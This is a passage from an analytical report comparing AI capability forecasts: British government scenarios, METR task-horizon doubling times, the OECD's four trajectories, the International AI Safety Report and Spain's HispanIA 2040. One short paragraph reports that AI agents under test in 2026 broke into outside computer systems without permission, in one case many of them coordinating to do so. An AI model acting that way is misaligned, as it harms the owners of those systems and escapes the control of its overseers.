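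### Two growth rates that don't match

The Government Office for Science reports in its introduction to the 2026 edition that the 50% task horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Its evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which is too slow to produce that rise over the same period.

The horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, a 180-fold increase. That is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.1 months on average. At one doubling every seven months, it would have doubled only 3.3 times and reached about 39 minutes.

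The seven-month figure comes from METR's original study, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025. Growth has been faster since then, and the estimate depends heavily on where the series starts.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Whole series since 2019 | 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days, or 2.9 months |
| March 2024 to February 2026, from the British report's two values | 3.1 months |
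| March 2023 to February 2026, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.6 months |

The starting value of 4 minutes is correct, but the choice of date makes growth look faster. Wikipedia's *METR*, which reproduces values from METR's tracker, lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 4 minutes in March 2024 and gives the same rounded figure for GPT-4 a year earlier. The office began its comparison at the end of a year in which the best horizon had barely changed. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 would have been just as accurate and would have given a doubling time of 4.6 months.

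The February 2026 value is for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. METR first put the model's horizon at 14 and a half hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corrected value as 11 hours 59 minutes, so the British office used the corrected figure.

One of the two METR works the office cites for the seven-month rate also gives a more recent rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months. An official who read only the British annex would think AI was progressing about half as fast as METR's recent data suggest.

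Part of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its older set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend. Both doubling times are still much shorter than seven months.

The faster growth may not last, though. A forum post from February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies can rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error behind many recent gains, only while it is a small part of their computing budget. This is a plausible reason to keep a doubling time of seven months as the cautious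 case, although four months better fits recent progress.

### When AI could do a month's work

On the office's middle path, AI does jobs that could take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve), which is 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon, or 3.8 doublings. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubles every four.

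The office's middle path allows until 2029 or 2030 for this ability to arrive. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about nine months for it to arrive as late as January 2029, and to about fifteen months for it to arrive at the end of 2030. By this measure, the path the office describes as a continuation of current trends is a marked slowdown.

There are good reasons not to take that result too literally. The office says it does not extrapolate from any single benchmark, and extending the trend to the end of 2030 shows why. The horizon would be nearly two working years if it doubled every seven months, and about 139 working years if it doubled every four months. The longer figure is hard to connect to any job one person does.

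The success rate also makes a large difference, and the office never states which rate its task lengths assume. An employer wouldn't keep an assistant who failed half the time, but at 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was only 1 hour 10 minutes, and the best horizon published by May 2026 was 3.1 hours.

| Starting value | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
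| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% success, February 2026 | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.8 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2028 |

The middle path looks much more like a continuation of the trend if we measure the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success and assume it doubles every seven months. The slow path also fits these assumptions, since it has AI doing days-long jobs and progress slowing only after 2028. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would grow to about 34 hours, or roughly four working days, by the end of 2028.

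The slow path no longer fits at the faster growth rate. If horizons keep doubling every four months until the end of 2028, even the 80% horizon will exceed two working months before the slowdown begins. AI on the slow path could then do far longer jobs than the office describes. Departments should ask the office which success rate and growth rate it assumed, because the slow path is consistent with only some combinations of the two.

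METR's tasks are mostly software, so they cover a narrower range than the remote work on the middle path. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they grew at similar rates. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would delay month-long work of this kind by about two years at the faster rate and three to four at the slower one, to between early 2029 and early 2032.

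That estimate depends on a gap METR measured in July 2025, which may have narrowed since. Still, the estimate supports the office's choice of 2029 or 2030 for general remote work better than the software trend does. A department that employs programmers should plan for an earlier date than one whose staff mostly handle cases through old websites.

### How far the measurements reach

In the formula for METR's curve, *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

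chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Opus 4.6's published horizons at 50% and 80% success imply a *β* of about 0.6. The same formula then gives Opus 4.6 a 17% chance of completing a month-long task. This figure is an untested extrapolation, because METR's set contains no task longer than 30 hours.

METR warns in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview, and the log had no newer entry by early September. An increase from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling, so nearly nine-tenths of the doublings projected between 12 hours and a month lie beyond what METR can measure reliably.

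METR has little data even below that limit. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human completion times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

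METR also tested how far its choices affect the result for Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers it to 9 hours, even though this improves the model's record. The occasional failure on an easy task flattens the whole curve and pushes up its far end.
- Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

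Most of the drop without public tasks comes from a few AI research tasks that reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is especially good. It passed every attempt at one task that its predecessor always failed. The drop could suggest that the model had seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

These errors shift projected dates less than their size suggests. When a quantity grows exponentially, overstating it by a factor of two moves the projected date by one doubling time, here four to seven months. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the month-long task to summer 2027 at the faster rate and autumn 2028 at the slower one. The same change raises the doubling time implied by the British figures only from 3.1 months to 3.4. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about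 a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the 18-fold difference between 39 minutes and 12 hours.

A bigger problem is that a horizon is hard to translate to real jobs. METR compares AI with people who have little background on the task, such as new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the project might finish the same work much faster. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the work as a whole rather than relying on automatic scoring.

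A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a one-month horizon might therefore be very dependable at some month-long jobs and useless at others. An employer would need to know which jobs it could do, and the horizon doesn't show that.

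### The slow path against late 2026

The office's slow path describes 2030 in enough detail to compare with AI in October 2026, and several of the features it describes have already appeared.

| Feature in 2030 on the slow path | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supports scientific advances | Appeared |
| Does jobs in easily checked fields that take an expert days | Appeared at 50% success |
| Speeds up AI research without fully automating it | Appeared |
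| Agents plan, delegate and check each other's work | Appeared in part |
| Outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation | Appeared in part |
| Has a basic ability to learn after release | Appeared, if stored memory counts |
| Guides robots through repetitive factory work | Appeared |
| Writes nearly all code | Not yet across the economy |
| Uses well-known apps and websites adeptly | Cannot be judged |
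| Matches a competent assistant and has a basic understanding of people | Cannot be judged |
| Is more reliable than in 2026, but still needs occasional help | Cannot be judged yet |

The evidence that AI can do days-long jobs is good but limited. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon equals a day and a half of work, and METR had to warn about values above 16 hours because newer models were reaching the limits of its tasks. The Government Office for Science cites research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. But at 80% success, the best published horizon in May was less than half a working day, which is too short for a department that needs dependable work to treat this feature as having arrived.

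The office's own evidence supports several of the other entries. The office reports that AI has outperformed experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions, and that developers already use AI to speed up important parts of their research. It also describes robots that can learn from their surroundings, although those outside controlled settings still have problems with hardware and data.

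Many AI systems probably meet the standard of "basic" learning after release, if stored memory counts as learning. They save information from earlier conversations and retrieve it later, which helps them adapt to a user. The office notes that AI systems still have no natural way to keep learning from experience, and that retraining can make them forget things they could do before.

Some of the evidence about agents comes from accidents. During 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems without permission, and in one case large numbers of them worked together to do it. These incidents are evidence that agents can coordinate and are skilled at cyber attack, but they don't show that agents can organise ordinary office work. They also suggest that keeping agents within their instructions is harder than Slow Burn's security score of 4 implies.

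The claim about code depends partly on how widely AI has been adopted. Most British firms still didn't use AI in early 2026, so people must still write much of the country's software, though software companies use AI much more than most. The office cites a 2025 statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code. That figure is too old to describe late 2026, and one company's share is weak evidence about other companies.

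The gap METR found in 2025 for using apps and websites is also too old to settle the matter. If AI's time horizons on these tasks have doubled every four months since, they would now be between several minutes and about an hour. AI would be clumsy at the low end of that range and fairly useful at the high end. The Government Office for Science also reports that the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets and make trades instead of only reading data. This shows how much access developers were giving AI, but not how well AI used it.

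The slow path also depends on AI still having certain limitations in 2030, such as producing few original ideas and losing skills it picks up after release. In June 2026 the office saw early signs of progress on original ideas. If AI overcomes several of these limitations well before 2030, the slow path will no longer be plausible, even if its other details are accurate.

The latest measurements showed little sign of a slowdown. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, tests an OpenAI model on problems it must answer without writing out its reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra is probably at 15 to 40 minutes, and the AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The result is uncertain, with a full range of 8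 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly every problem in the test. It also measures something different from METR's usual horizon, so the two shouldn't go on the same chart. Still, this is a case of AI reaching a level about four years earlier than researchers expected.

So many of Slow Burn's features already exist that it resembles 2026 with better reliability and wider use more than a forecast of slow progress to 2030. This makes it more useful for planning around a stall in 2026 or 2027, a purpose the office didn't intend. The scenario set leaves out such a stall, but an official could adapt Slow Burn by removing the few abilities that haven't arrived and keeping most of the rest.

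## The OECD's four trajectories and the International AI Safety Report

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published four months before the British scenarios, includes a future they leave out, in which AI progress stops soon. The paper, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, describes four paths: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues assign no probabilities to these paths and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out.

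Hobbs and colleagues published the paper on 3 February 2026, using information up to October 2025. It is a working paper and, according to a notice at the front, should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Delegations from nine countries, including Britain, Spain, India and Saudi Arabia, commented on the paper, but doing so doesn't commit their governments to anything in it.

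### Nine scales with five levels

The paper describes each path with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines the levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages. The middle levels often have standard tests, while the higher ones cover abilities that are still difficult for AI and that researchers may not yet know how to test. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A rating is the highest level at which the best AI in that field performs reliably, so the nine ratings can come from different systems.

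| Scale | Late 2024 | Stalls, 2030 | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 | Accelerates, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
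| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The OECD finalised the starting scores in November 2024, so they were already old when the paper came out, yet Hobbs and colleagues label the differences "change from 2025". Progress Stalls therefore has the late-2024 scores, although its text describes AI much like the best systems of 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The project team accepted in the OECD's *From PISA to AI* that the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems and planned to do this in early 2026.

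The scales are also coarse. Language and social interaction have the same scores on the slowed and continued paths, so an official cannot use either to tell which path the world is on. The OECD had no formal tests for social interaction or creativity and relied on expert judgement. The 2030 scores are also judgements, and Hobbs and colleagues call them hypothetical.

### What would put AI on each path

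Progress would stall only if larger models stopped bringing gains or companies stopped paying for them, and no new idea as important as the transformer took their place. Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-4.5 as a possible warning sign. OpenAI marketed it as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, but users who compared answers didn't prefer it, though it scored much better on many benchmarks. Hobbs and colleagues also think that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030 and that even disappointing growth in model size would bring some improvement. Their evidence supports a slowdown better than a complete stall.

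Progress could slow if the training behind recent "reasoning" models, which works best where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to other work. The computing power used for this training had been growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expected it to approach the total compute available for training in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. Their evidence against a slowdown includes the $736 billion that the five highest-spending American companies expected to invest in 2025 and 2026. Better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

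The case for continued progress depends heavily on physical inputs. The paper cites estimates that developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030. That might take 6 gigawatts of electricity, nearly a third of what all American data centres used at the time of the estimate. Electricity would probably be the first limit on further growth, around 2030. Developers would also need at least a partial substitute for continual learning, a model's ability to keep building knowledge and skills after release.

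In the Progress Accelerates trajectory, AI increasingly helps to develop better AI. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved several algorithms used in AI, but the evidence on ordinary programming is mixed. Trials at three large companies found that coding assistants helped developers finish tasks 26% faster, while another found that they slowed experienced developers by about 20%, though those developers believed they had worked faster. The trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Shortages of energy and chips could also hold back AI research even if programming became almost effortless.

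All four paths assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The paper adds eight variants for cases where they don't, or where AI goes further. In "Forgetful AI", systems are creative and can do work with many steps, but fail at retaining new information for long. In "Digital-Only AI", systems are good at office work, but robots barely improve. A labour ministry would probably find these two variants more useful than another estimate of the average pace, because each would affect different workers.

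### The calculations behind the paths

Hobbs and colleagues also extend METR's task horizons to mid-2030, as one input among several. For software, they start from a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and assume it doubles every seven months.

| Path | Assumption | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the starting value | 4 hours | Half a day |
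| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 6 |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | About 72 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | More than 90 |

The last two columns differ so much because the OECD counts in 24-hour days. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 days around the clock but three and a half months of full-time work. A reader who takes the "24 days" as working days would underestimate the duration for AI on the continued path by a factor of three.

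Measured progress overtook the stalled path almost immediately. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours, three times the level at which software horizons stop on that path. METR's change of tasks explains only part of the difference. Even the slowed path wouldn't reach 12 hours until at least mid-2027. Progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. A department using the stalled path should start it from current AI, not from the OECD's figures.

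The paper comes closest to forecasting human-level AI in an annex. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, AI would reach the level described in Progress Accelerates in 2027. With a 3% speed-up, it would get there in 2034, and with no speed-up, in 2037. The paper uses a speed-up of 10%, which it calls "relatively arbitrary", and arrives at 2030.

The dates follow from a simple formula. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, the time for *n* doublings is:

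months = 7 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*

All four dates fit a threshold about 20 doublings above the autumn 2025 level, a millionfold increase that would raise the horizon at 80% success from 26 minutes to more than 200 working years. Yet the authors assume that task length stops being a useful measure beyond one month. The formula also makes the horizon infinite after 7/*r* months, or less than two years at 30%, so the 2027 date largely follows from the formula's assumptions. The 2037 date depends more on the doubling time. Steady doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's recent data, would move it to 2032.

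### How strong is "plausible"?

Hobbs and colleagues also consider the variants plausible, including superintelligence. Their range for 2030 therefore covers almost any outcome, from AI much like that of 2025 to AI that surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

The nine experts in computer science and robotics interviewed for the paper expected a narrower range of outcomes in 2030, matching Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them still considered a wide range plausible, and some thought the fastest path possible by 2030. Asked when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would exceed people at most relevant abilities, some expected this in later decades and others doubted it would happen even then, though the paper gives no specific years.

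### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) worked with the OECD to include the four paths in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which brought them to a much wider official audience. World leaders mandated this series of reports at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 report.

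Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other American companies did review the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the content. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Their support shows that they wanted a shared account of the evidence, but it does not show that they accept the report's range for 2030.

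In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. This agrees with the OECD paper, but a government that cites both is mostly citing the same group of people. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, six of the others are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and an eighth works at the AI Security Institute. Members of the report's writing team also contributed to the OECD paper.

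The Safety Report contains one estimate of how likely rapid acceleration is, from a pilot study that asked forecasters for the probability that AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These figures don't translate directly into a probability for Progress Accelerates, but they suggest that officials should treat it as more than a remote possibility.

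The International AI Safety Report projects from current trends that AI will complete software tasks that take people several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with 80% success. METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours at that success rate in May 2026, so AI reached the 2027 level early. The 2030 projection is closer than it looks to the month-long tasks in the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, which appears in the same chapter. At 80% success, the OECD's trend gives about 110 hours in mid-2030, which is four or five days around the clock but nearly three weeks of full-time work.

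The chapter's figures for computing power are harder to reconcile. Its summary gives 125-fold growth by 2030 in the computing power behind the largest models, but a later passage gives about 3,000-fold if growth continues at five times a year. At that rate, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the two figures probably cover different periods.

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes between the arrival of a capability and its adoption. Coding assistants spread among programmers within one to four years, while other sectors face longer delays from regulation, cost and a lack of expertise. Experts disagree about whether those delays will shrink. A law could therefore come too early if it assumes rapid adoption, or prove too weak when the technology spreads if it assumes slow adoption. The report recommends tracking tests on real-world tasks,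 the rate of new algorithms and the appearance of new kinds of capability. Departments could use these measures to start developing the warning signs missing from the British guidance, though the report sets no thresholds.

### Four paths against three

The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios into slowed, continued and accelerated progress. These resemble the OECD's three faster paths, but scenarios with similar names describe different levels of AI capability.

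| | OECD | British scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| When a slowdown begins | After 2025 | After 2028 |
| Weakest AI in 2030 | Similar to that of 2025 | Writes nearly all code and does some jobs that take days |
| Continued progress | Below human level on all nine scales | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks |
| AI like a remote worker | Fastest path | Middle path, for most of the work |
| Fastest path | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

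The lowest British path is close to Progress Slows, since both describe AI as something like a useful assistant. The British path describes AI that is more capable in software, partly because it was written after several more months of rapid progress and delays the slowdown by three years. The Safety Report's summary also has three outcomes, but it combines the OECD's stall and slowdown, so anyone who reads only that summary could miss how different they are. On the stalled path, AI in 2030 still needs detailed instructions and checking, while on the slowed path it can often do days of work without help.

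AI can do month-long jobs in both the OECD's and the British office's scenarios of continued progress. It reaches human level at most tasks in the British scenario but on none of the OECD's scales, mainly because the two measure ability differently. The OECD gives a 5 only when AI can do everything that makes up an ability, so one persistent weakness keeps the score at 4. AI in its scenario "outclasses" experts in many kinds of structured reasoning but still gets a 4 for problem solving. The British office counts the tasks at which AI matches people, so strengths in some can make up for weaknesses in others. The OECD's human standard also varies, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

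Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends heavily on how it is defined. It arrives on two paths out of three under the British glossary's definition, but on none of the four main paths under the OECD paper's. The OECD version requires level 5 on all nine scales, including physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Even Progress Accelerates reaches only level 4 on those two, and AGI appears only as a "speculative" variant of that path. The OECD's framework is also inconsistent, because it describes AGI as matching human cognitive and social abilities, without mentioning physical ones, but then proposes level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark.

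### Use by governments

It is hard to find a government that has openly built the four paths into its own plans. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page about the Safety Report, repeats the finding that AI progress could slow, plateau or continue by 2030, but does not apply it to a budget, a law or a workforce plan.

The British scenarios are the most likely to have been influenced by the OECD paper. In their middle path, AI relies on stored knowledge and regular automated retraining instead of true continual learning, and the OECD describes almost the same workaround in Progress Continues. Britain's delegation had commented on the OECD paper, and a member of the AI Security Institute had been interviewed for it. The British office may well have drawn on the OECD's work, but two groups consulting many of the same experts could also have arrived at similar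 descriptions independently.

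## Spain's 2040 study and other long-range reports

*HispanIA 2040* (2025), a study by the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, the foresight office in the Spanish prime minister's department, examines what AI could do for Spain over the next 15 years or more. It does not forecast that AI will match or surpass people at cognitive tasks this century. A year later, the OECD published a paper with four paths for AI, on which Spain's delegation commented. On the fastest path, AI reaches that level by 2030.

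In his prologue, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez promises that "something" will not become "someone", at least not in the coming decades. He writes that AGI does not exist yet and probably won't this century. He calls the delay good news because it gives governments and civil society time to debate the technology, pass laws and set limits. His argument depends on the date, because if AGI came in 2032, most of that time would be gone.

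On its English web page, the National Office of Foresight and Strategy (the same body) presents the study as a complement to Spain's 2024 AI strategy, a roadmap that covered only 2024 and 2025. The study is not itself a law or a strategy, but a ministry will find it harder to ignore a claim about AGI that the serving prime minister has signed.

### Why the study expects a late AGI

In the introduction, the office claims that most experts agree, despite high uncertainty, that an all-powerful AI able to replace and control people will not exist this century. Such an AI is a much harder milestone than AGI, so an expert could rule it out and still expect AI to match people at most cognitive tasks by 2040.

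The evidence for the claim is thin. The figure beside it compares AI with people on seven kinds of test, from handwriting recognition to complex reasoning, but past test scores can't show what experts expect. According to the endnote, some of the world's leading AI experts think AI could overtake people at every economically relevant task within 5 to 20 years, while others think fundamental limitations will prevent the automation of many tasks for the foreseeable future. The note cites no survey and doesn't indicate which group is larger. Counted from January 2025, 5 to 20 years is 2030 to 2045, and two-thirds of that range falls before 2040.

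The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia also gives its own reasons. It argues that people can always invent new, more sophisticated tasks that technology will take time to master, and that instinct, creativity, empathy and consciousness are hard to replicate. It adds that people are social beings, so their experience of life is not comparable to that of a machine, however autonomous.

The point about new tasks matters most for planning because it concerns work. It holds only if people invent and learn new tasks faster than AI learns them, but an AI that met the usual definitions of AGI would probably learn many of them about as fast as a person. The office mentions a version of this objection in an endnote. Human brains have limited processing capacity, and the people it calls techno-pessimists think AI could exceed the brain's complexity and push humans out of jobs and institutions.

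Consciousness and lived experience are much less useful to a planner for judging timing. A government needs to know when AI can do the work of a tax inspector or a programmer, and a system might do that work without being conscious. Sánchez may well be right that AI will not become a person, but Spain could still have AGI in the 2030s.

Creativity does matter for timing, since research and design depend on it, and the study is less definite here. One chart sorts abilities into those AI has, those it will have soon and those that remain uncertain. The "soon" list includes explaining its own processes and recognising complex emotions. Producing original scientific knowledge is on the uncertain list, along with self-awareness, empathy and deep cultural understanding, and "uncertain" is a much weaker claim than "probably not this century".

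The strength of the claim varies elsewhere too. Sánchez writes that AI won't change from something into someone in the coming decades, but by the end of his argument in the introduction, he says it never will. The English page, by contrast, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty surrounding AI's ability to approximate human intelligence". An official who read only that page would get a very different idea of what Spain assumes.

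### Planning with existing AI

According to AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, 12 experts conducted the study under the office's leadership. They organised it around five national challenges: modernising the economy, strengthening the welfare state, achieving environmental sustainability, reinforcing security and defence, and reducing inequality. For each challenge, they chose already tested uses of AI, then estimated the effect of many of them across Spain.

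The office accepts that AI may gain abilities within a few years that nobody contemplates today, but considers the current state of the technology a more useful guide for public action. This rule does more to keep AGI out of the study than the claim about the century does. Nobody can run a trial of a technology that doesn't exist, so the rule would have excluded AGI even if the office had expected it in 2030.

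| Use of AI | Evidence from earlier studies | Estimate for Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and customer service | Productivity gains of 14 to 40% | Labour productivity up 4 to 13% at current levels of adoption |
| Personalised advice for jobseekers | Employability up 3 to 5% | 78,700 to 131,000 more placements a year |
| Finding leaks in water networks | Losses down by up to 70% | 486.5 million cubic metres saved a year |
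| Irrigation | Water demand down by up to 20% | Nearly 3.1 billion cubic metres saved a year if every system used it |
| Timing of traffic lights | Emissions at junctions down 10% | 2.85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided a year |

Officials can check these figures, unlike most claims about AI in 2040. The savings on water and traffic would be worth having whenever AGI arrives. The estimate for jobseekers is less robust. The office adds 3 to 5% to the 2.6 million placements that public employment services made in 2023, which is reasonable if employers still need about as many people. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, where employers automate most remote work, a better matching service would have far fewer vacancies to offer.

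The office expects the number of Spaniards using tools such as ChatGPT to grow from 4 million to more than 17 million by 2040. It also expects AI to do a company's accounts, settle taxes and automate whole production lines by then. In the slowest British scenario, AI already does days-long jobs by 2030 in fields where work is easy to check, which may well include accounting.

The office treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, the combustion engine or the internet, that spreads into most industries and makes them more productive. It therefore expects higher productivity to raise wages, workers to spend more, and firms to hire more people to meet the demand. In the office's view, technology always ends up creating more jobs than it destroys. It cites a 2013 forecast that automation would destroy up to half of American jobs within a decade or two, and observes that roughly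 the opposite happened.

The chain holds as long as firms meet the extra demand by hiring people. With AGI, they could meet much of it by running more AI, so output could rise without raising wages or adding jobs. Electricity is a poor precedent for this because electric motors couldn't do the new jobs that electricity created.

The study sets targets for ten indicators in 2030 and 2040. The share of small and medium-sized firms that use AI, for example, should rise from 8.3% to 25% in 2030 and 75% in 2040. The share of people with basic digital skills should rise from 66% to 100% by 2040. The indicators cover Spain's people, firms, investment and exports, but none measures what AI can do, so the government could meet every 2030 target without noticing that its assumption about AGI had failed.

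The study ends with twelve priority actions, several of which would also be useful if AGI arrived early. AESIA lists tools for auditing AI models, a national protocol for cybersecurity incidents, and a binding United Nations agreement that would keep autonomous weapons under human control and prevent AI from accessing nuclear weapons. Another action would bring taxes on capital income closer to those on labour. That would probably matter more with AGI, because a larger share of national income might go to the owners of AI systems and the computers that run them. Most of the other actions promote AI adoption, through measures such as subsidies for small firms and virtual agents that help people deal with public offices. At the launch, Sánchez also announced €150 million to help Spanish firms use AI.

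### The assumption in 2026

There is a good case for assuming no AGI in plans that run to 2040. The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), so a Spanish minister who made that assumption would probably be right. Firms are also slow to adopt new technology, as the 8.3% figure shows, so the gains from existing AI could take most of the period to arrive.

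The claim about the century looks much worse. Using a demanding definition, the same panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, nearly the opposite of what Sánchez wrote. Its survey came more than a year after the Spanish study, so the office couldn't have used it. But the office had already cited experts who expected AI to outperform people at all economically relevant work by 2045 at the latest, and it gave no reason for discounting them.

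AI has also improved quickly since the study came out. The best task horizon grew about sixfold between April 2025 and February 2026. The British Government Office for Science noted early progress on original ideas, which is closely related to original science, one of the abilities the Spanish study listed as uncertain. This progress makes experiments with 2023 chatbots a weaker basis for estimates that run to 2040, though it doesn't show that AGI will arrive before then.

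A 20% chance is also large enough to plan for. Governments build defences against once-in-a-century floods, which have about a 14% chance of happening in any 15-year period. The Spanish office could have kept its method and its five challenges and added one chapter on what would change in each if AI could do most office work by 2032. Some of its estimates include a more optimistic case, but those cases vary things like how much of a doctor's paperwork AI takes over, with the same doctors still at work.

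### The last edition of *Global Trends*

American intelligence analysts also looked ahead to 2040, but they left the date of AGI open. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published a *Global Trends* report every four years from 1997, each meant to help a new administration early in its term. The council explains in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that it aimed to prepare readers for several possible futures, without making a specific prediction for 2040. It notes that the reports give its own perspective, not US policy or the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies.

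ODNI's *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, covers AGI in its technology chapter with a definition and a chart. It defines AGI as a system that may in future match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. The chart runs from 1970 to 2060 and includes examples of narrow AI such as spam filters, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The label for AGI reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

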